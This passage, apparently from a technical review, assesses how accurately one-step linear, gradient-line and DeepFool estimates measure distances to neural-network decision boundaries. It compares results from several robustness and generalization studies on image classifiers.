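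The reference distance was found by minimizing the L2 distance from each image to a point where the two softmax outputs were equal, using algorithms from three optimization packages and one custom algorithm. These almost always converged to the same point, although interior-point algorithms found a closer one for fewer than 5% of images. This agreement is good evidence that the reference is close to the true distance, but not proof, because the searches all started from the image itself and could have settled on the same local solution.

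Below a distance of 0.01, the one-step estimate was too small by a factor of about 2. At larger distances it was too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. The gradient-line distance averaged 1.06 times the reference.

Both methods follow the same direction, so almost all of the one-step estimate's error was in the length. If the estimate is one-twentieth of the crossing distance, the gap falls 20 times as fast at the image as it does on average along the line.

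Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also measured the angle between the gradient and the direction of the closest boundary point they found. The angle tended to grow with distance, and they concluded that the gradient's direction is not very reliable. However, their line search suggests that a direction can be noticeably wrong and still give nearly the right distance.

The average of 1.06 may leave out the hardest cases. For 7% of the images, the gradient line left the range of valid images before it crossed the boundary, and the paper is unclear about whether the average includes these images. The optimizer's boundary points were all valid images.

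The paper also doesn't state whether the one-step formula used logits or softmax outputs, but it says the network's outputs came from softmax, which suggests the formula used those. But softmax cannot explain the underestimates, because with two classes it can only raise the estimate.

The factor of 2 close to the boundary is harder to explain, because the estimate should normally become accurate there. If the second derivative along the line is constant, a factor of 2 requires the slope to fall to zero by the crossing. The network may have been that strongly curved at a scale of 0.01. Alternatively, the numerator and denominator in the formula may not have matched. With two softmax outputs, dividing the predicted class's excess over 0.5 by the gradient of the difference between the outputs gives exactly half the correct value. If that happened, correcting it would reduce the largest errors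 from a factor of 20 to about 10, which is still far from accurate.

These factors come from one small network and do not provide a correction for others, where the estimate can also be far too large.

### Line search and DeepFool on four datasets

Brau and colleagues tested gradient-line and DeepFool distances on ordinary image classifiers, but not the one-step estimate. Their reference came from a penalty method, which minimizes

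‖δ‖₂ + c · max(0, z_c(x + δ) − max over k ≠ c of z_k(x + δ)),

where the c in front of the second term is a penalty weight, not the class. A large weight pushes the perturbation across the boundary, and a small one keeps it short. They refined the weight by 12 rounds of bisection, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each round.

Dividing their average distances by the average reference gives these ratios:

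| Dataset | Network | Average reference | Gradient-line ÷ reference | DeepFool ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 0.42 | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 0.49 | 2.22 | 1.47 |
| German traffic signs | MicronNet | 2.62 | 1.40 | 1.20 |

The gradient-line figures use a separate search for each rival class. DeepFool was more accurate on three of the datasets, by a wide margin on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST the line searches did slightly better, but only because there were nine of them; a single search using the predicted class's lead over its strongest rival was less accurate than DeepFool.

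The line search was much more accurate near the boundary. Brau and colleagues recorded the smallest reference distance at which any image's gradient-line distance exceeded the reference by a given factor, using a random 60% of the test images:

| Dataset | First image above √2 times the reference | As a share of the average reference | First image above twice the reference | As a share of the average reference |
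|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.37 | 28% | 0.72 | 54% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 14% | 0.12 | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 26% | 0.17 | 34% |
| German traffic signs | 0.58 | 22% | 0.87 | 33% |

A single image with a bad estimate determines each of these distances, so the estimates for many images farther out may still be accurate. But the theorem that Brau and colleagues proved for images close to the boundary rules out an excess of a factor of 2, so the table shows that the theorem's conditions fail for some images whose distance is well below the average.

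These thresholds are not guaranteed to hold for new images either. When Brau and colleagues ran four attacks on the classifiers, at least one image that was close enough to the boundary for the estimated bound to apply had an adversarial example closer than the bound allowed. They found no such images for MNIST or traffic signs.

### Why the two line-search results disagree

The same method gave an average excess of 6% in one study and up to 122% in the other. The experiments differ in several ways, so we can't tell from their results what caused the gap.

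The number of input values is one possible explanation. The ship-and-plane network had 200, while Brau's networks had 784 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 6,912 for traffic signs. With more input values, there are more directions away from the gradient line in which a closer part of the boundary may lie. But traffic signs had the most input values and a lower ratio than CIFAR-10. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had ratios of 1.24 and 1.78 despite using the same image size and network architecture, so what the network has learned must also matter.

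Smoothness may also contribute. The error function has a continuous derivative, but the gradient of a ReLU network such as ResNet-32 jumps at the edge of every linear region. That gradient can also point in a direction that is useful only very close to the image.

Some of the difference could come from how the results were averaged. The 1.06 figure appears to be the average of the per-image ratios, while the ratios in the table divide one average distance by another, which gives more weight to images far from the boundary. For example, if one image has a reference distance of 0.1 and a gradient-line distance of 0.1, and another has 1 and 2.2, the average of their ratios is 1.6, but the ratio of their averages is 2.09. Excluding the 7% of images whose line left the valid range would lower the first study's average further.

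For ordinary image classifiers, the range from 1.24 to 2.22 is the better guide because it comes from tests on complete images, with 10 or 43 classes and common architectures. If the reference distances are too long, the true ratios are higher than the measured ones.

### Points between two networks' boundaries

The linear formula worked well in one experiment. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) studied how far a network's decision boundary moves when training starts from different random weights. They trained ReLU networks to separate odd digits from even ones in MNIST, using only the top ten principal components of the images. They then averaged the outputs of 20 networks and examined the test images that a single network f and the average f̄ classified differently.

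For 200 such images, they followed the gradient of f from the image and compared the point where f reached zero with the linear prediction. The networks had 938, 13,623 and about 6.4 million parameters. Even for the smallest network, the middle half of the crossings fell within a narrow interval. The prediction was more accurate for larger networks.

This test compares the one-step estimate with the distance to the boundary along the gradient line, so it measures the error in length but not the error in direction. The plot's caption gives the numerator of the prediction as f − f̄, but for the distance to f's own boundary it should be f alone, so it is unclear which quantity was tested.

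The images were also unusually favourable to the estimate because they were close to the boundary, where curvature causes little error. Since f and f̄ have opposite signs at each image, |f(x)| can be no larger than |f(x) − f̄(x)|. Geiger and colleagues found that the difference between f and f̄ shrinks roughly as N^(−1/4) for large networks with N parameters. The larger networks were therefore tested at smaller values of |f(x)|, so the improvement with size does not show that larger networks are more linear at a fixed distance from the boundary.

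The result is consistent with large errors far from the boundary. It fits less well with the factor of 2 that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found at very short distances, but the two networks have different inputs, so a distance of 0.01 may not mean the same thing in both.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Linear estimates should be more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which have less curvature. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' comparison of DeepFool with SuperDeepFool gives some support for this. On ImageNet, DeepFool's median distance was 3.4 times SuperDeepFool's for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.7 times for an adversarially trained one.

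The robustly trained MNIST network is an exception, with the largest ratio. Robust training also moves the boundary farther away, so the gradient can change more before reaching it, even if it changes more slowly. A vision transformer and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 both had a ratio of 2.9, so this comparison is no evidence that transformers are easier or harder for DeepFool.

None of these figures measures the one-step estimate, and they say little about networks trained on single-step attacks, whose gradients can be misleading.

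### Ranking inputs by distance

Some uses need only the order of the distances, such as finding the images whose classification an attacker could change most easily. An estimate that is always five times too small preserves this order, but errors that vary between images can change it. If the formula underestimates one image's distance by a factor of 2 and another's by a factor of 20, it ranks them wrongly whenever the second image is farther from the boundary but less than ten times as far.

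Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the logit gap between the top two classes ranks images in the same order as their L∞ distance to the decision boundary. The logit gap is the numerator of the one-step estimate for the runner-up class, without the gradient term. They call a network margin-consistent if the two rankings agree on all inputs, and prove that a threshold on the logit gap can separate robust from vulnerable inputs at every radius if and only if the network is margin-consistent.

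The reference distances come from running FAB without a limit on the perturbation size on all 10,000 test images. As a check, the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary was compared with accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks and 0.48 for CIFAR-100 networks. The check covers only one radius, and AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, so the two measurements are not fully independent.

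They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All 32 networks had robust training:

| Networks | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Robust images flagged when catching 95% of vulnerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | 0.68–0.82 | 84–91% | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 exception | 0.28 | 64% | 83% |
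| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 exception | 0.43 | 72% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 0.74–0.85 | 87–93% | 12–30% |

In the last column, an image counts as vulnerable if FAB reached the boundary within 8/255. For most of the networks, the logit gap is useful for choosing images for a slower attack or a formal check. For the two exceptions, a threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable images also flags most of the robust ones.

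Both exceptions were trained with methods that directly enlarge input margins. Such training might weaken the link between logits and distance, but two networks are too few to establish this. Neither exception was a weak classifier. Of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, the WideResNet-28-10 had the highest accuracy on clean images and the third-highest under attack. Ngnawé and colleagues found no relation between a network's robust accuracy and how well its logit gaps ranked images.

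Limiting a network's slope does not guarantee the right order either. If the gap can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, an image 1 unit from the boundary may have a gap of 0.9 while an image 2 units away has a gap of 0.5. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the gap ranks images correctly when the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary. In line with this, they found that the distance between an image and its adversarial example in input space correlated with the distance between their outputs at the last hidden layer, and that this second distance correlated with the logit gap.

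The two exceptions retained some information about distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network on 5,000 training images to predict the FAB distance from the last hidden layer's output. Its predictions raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62. The share of robust images flagged fell from 83% to 51% for one network and to 33% for the other.

Three of the 32 networks were XCiT transformers. Their correlations were 0.71 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100, within the range of the convolutional networks.

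The study leaves out ordinary networks because nearly all their images are vulnerable at the usual radius. It also does not show whether dividing by the gradient norm would improve the ranking. The correlation could weaken if training continues well after a network fits every training image. The hidden-layer outputs of each class then tend to gather around a single point, and Ngnawé and colleagues warn that this could remove the differences that make the logit gap informative.

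### Ranking networks by average distance

One-step estimates can also help to predict which networks will do well on unseen data. Jiang and colleagues calculated them at the input and at three hidden layers, summarized each layer's distribution with five statistics, and fitted a linear regression to the difference between training and test accuracy. R² is the share of the variation between networks that the regression explains:

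| Networks | Number | Adjusted R² | R² on held-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The regression could produce these strong results even if the distance estimates were inaccurate. It uses the logarithms of the statistics, so if every estimate at a layer were five times too small, each logarithm would shift by the same amount and the constant term would offset the shift. The coefficients could similarly compensate for an error that grows as a fixed power of the distance.

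Most of the predictive power may also come from the hidden layers. Using only the best single layer lowered the adjusted R² for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 0.87 to 0.44. Jiang and colleagues also compared two networks, one that was trained with some wrong labels and had 55.2% test accuracy, and another that had 85.1%. The more accurate network had larger estimated distances at the hidden layers but slightly smaller ones at the input.

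In *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* (2024), Mouton, Theunissen and Davel tested the input estimates separately on 550 networks from a public competition on predicting generalization, divided into eight groups by architecture and dataset. For each network, they averaged the one-step estimate over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images, then measured how well these averages ranked the networks in each group by test accuracy.

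They also tried a constrained distance that allows only perturbations along the training data's main principal components. If the rows of a matrix P are these components, the first-order formula becomes

g(x) / ‖P∇g(x)‖₂.

Removing the other directions cannot lengthen the gradient, so this value is never smaller than the ordinary estimate for the same rival. Mouton and colleagues repeated the linearization, as DeepFool does, and clipped each new point to the range of the data. These are the values of Kendall's τ for the two input distances and for one-step estimates at the first hidden layer:

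| Group | One-step estimate at the input | First hidden layer | Constrained distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Network in Network, house numbers | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Fully connected with batch normalization, CINIC-10 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Fully connected without it, CINIC-10 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Network in Network, flowers | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Network in Network, pets | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
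| VGG, Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 with augmented images | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

In two groups, networks with larger estimates at the input tended to be slightly less accurate. The constrained distance did better in every group except the fully connected networks without batch normalization.

The low correlations are with test accuracy, so they do not show that the one-step estimate ranks networks badly by true distance. Mouton and colleagues found that unconstrained DeepFool distances predicted test accuracy less well than the one-step estimate did, even though DeepFool repeats the linearization and so normally gives a more accurate distance.

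Their explanation is that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction that has little to do with the data. For example, the border pixels in MNIST are black in every training image. A network may be very sensitive to these pixels, which makes the distance to the boundary short, but this sensitivity does not affect its accuracy on test images whose borders are also black.
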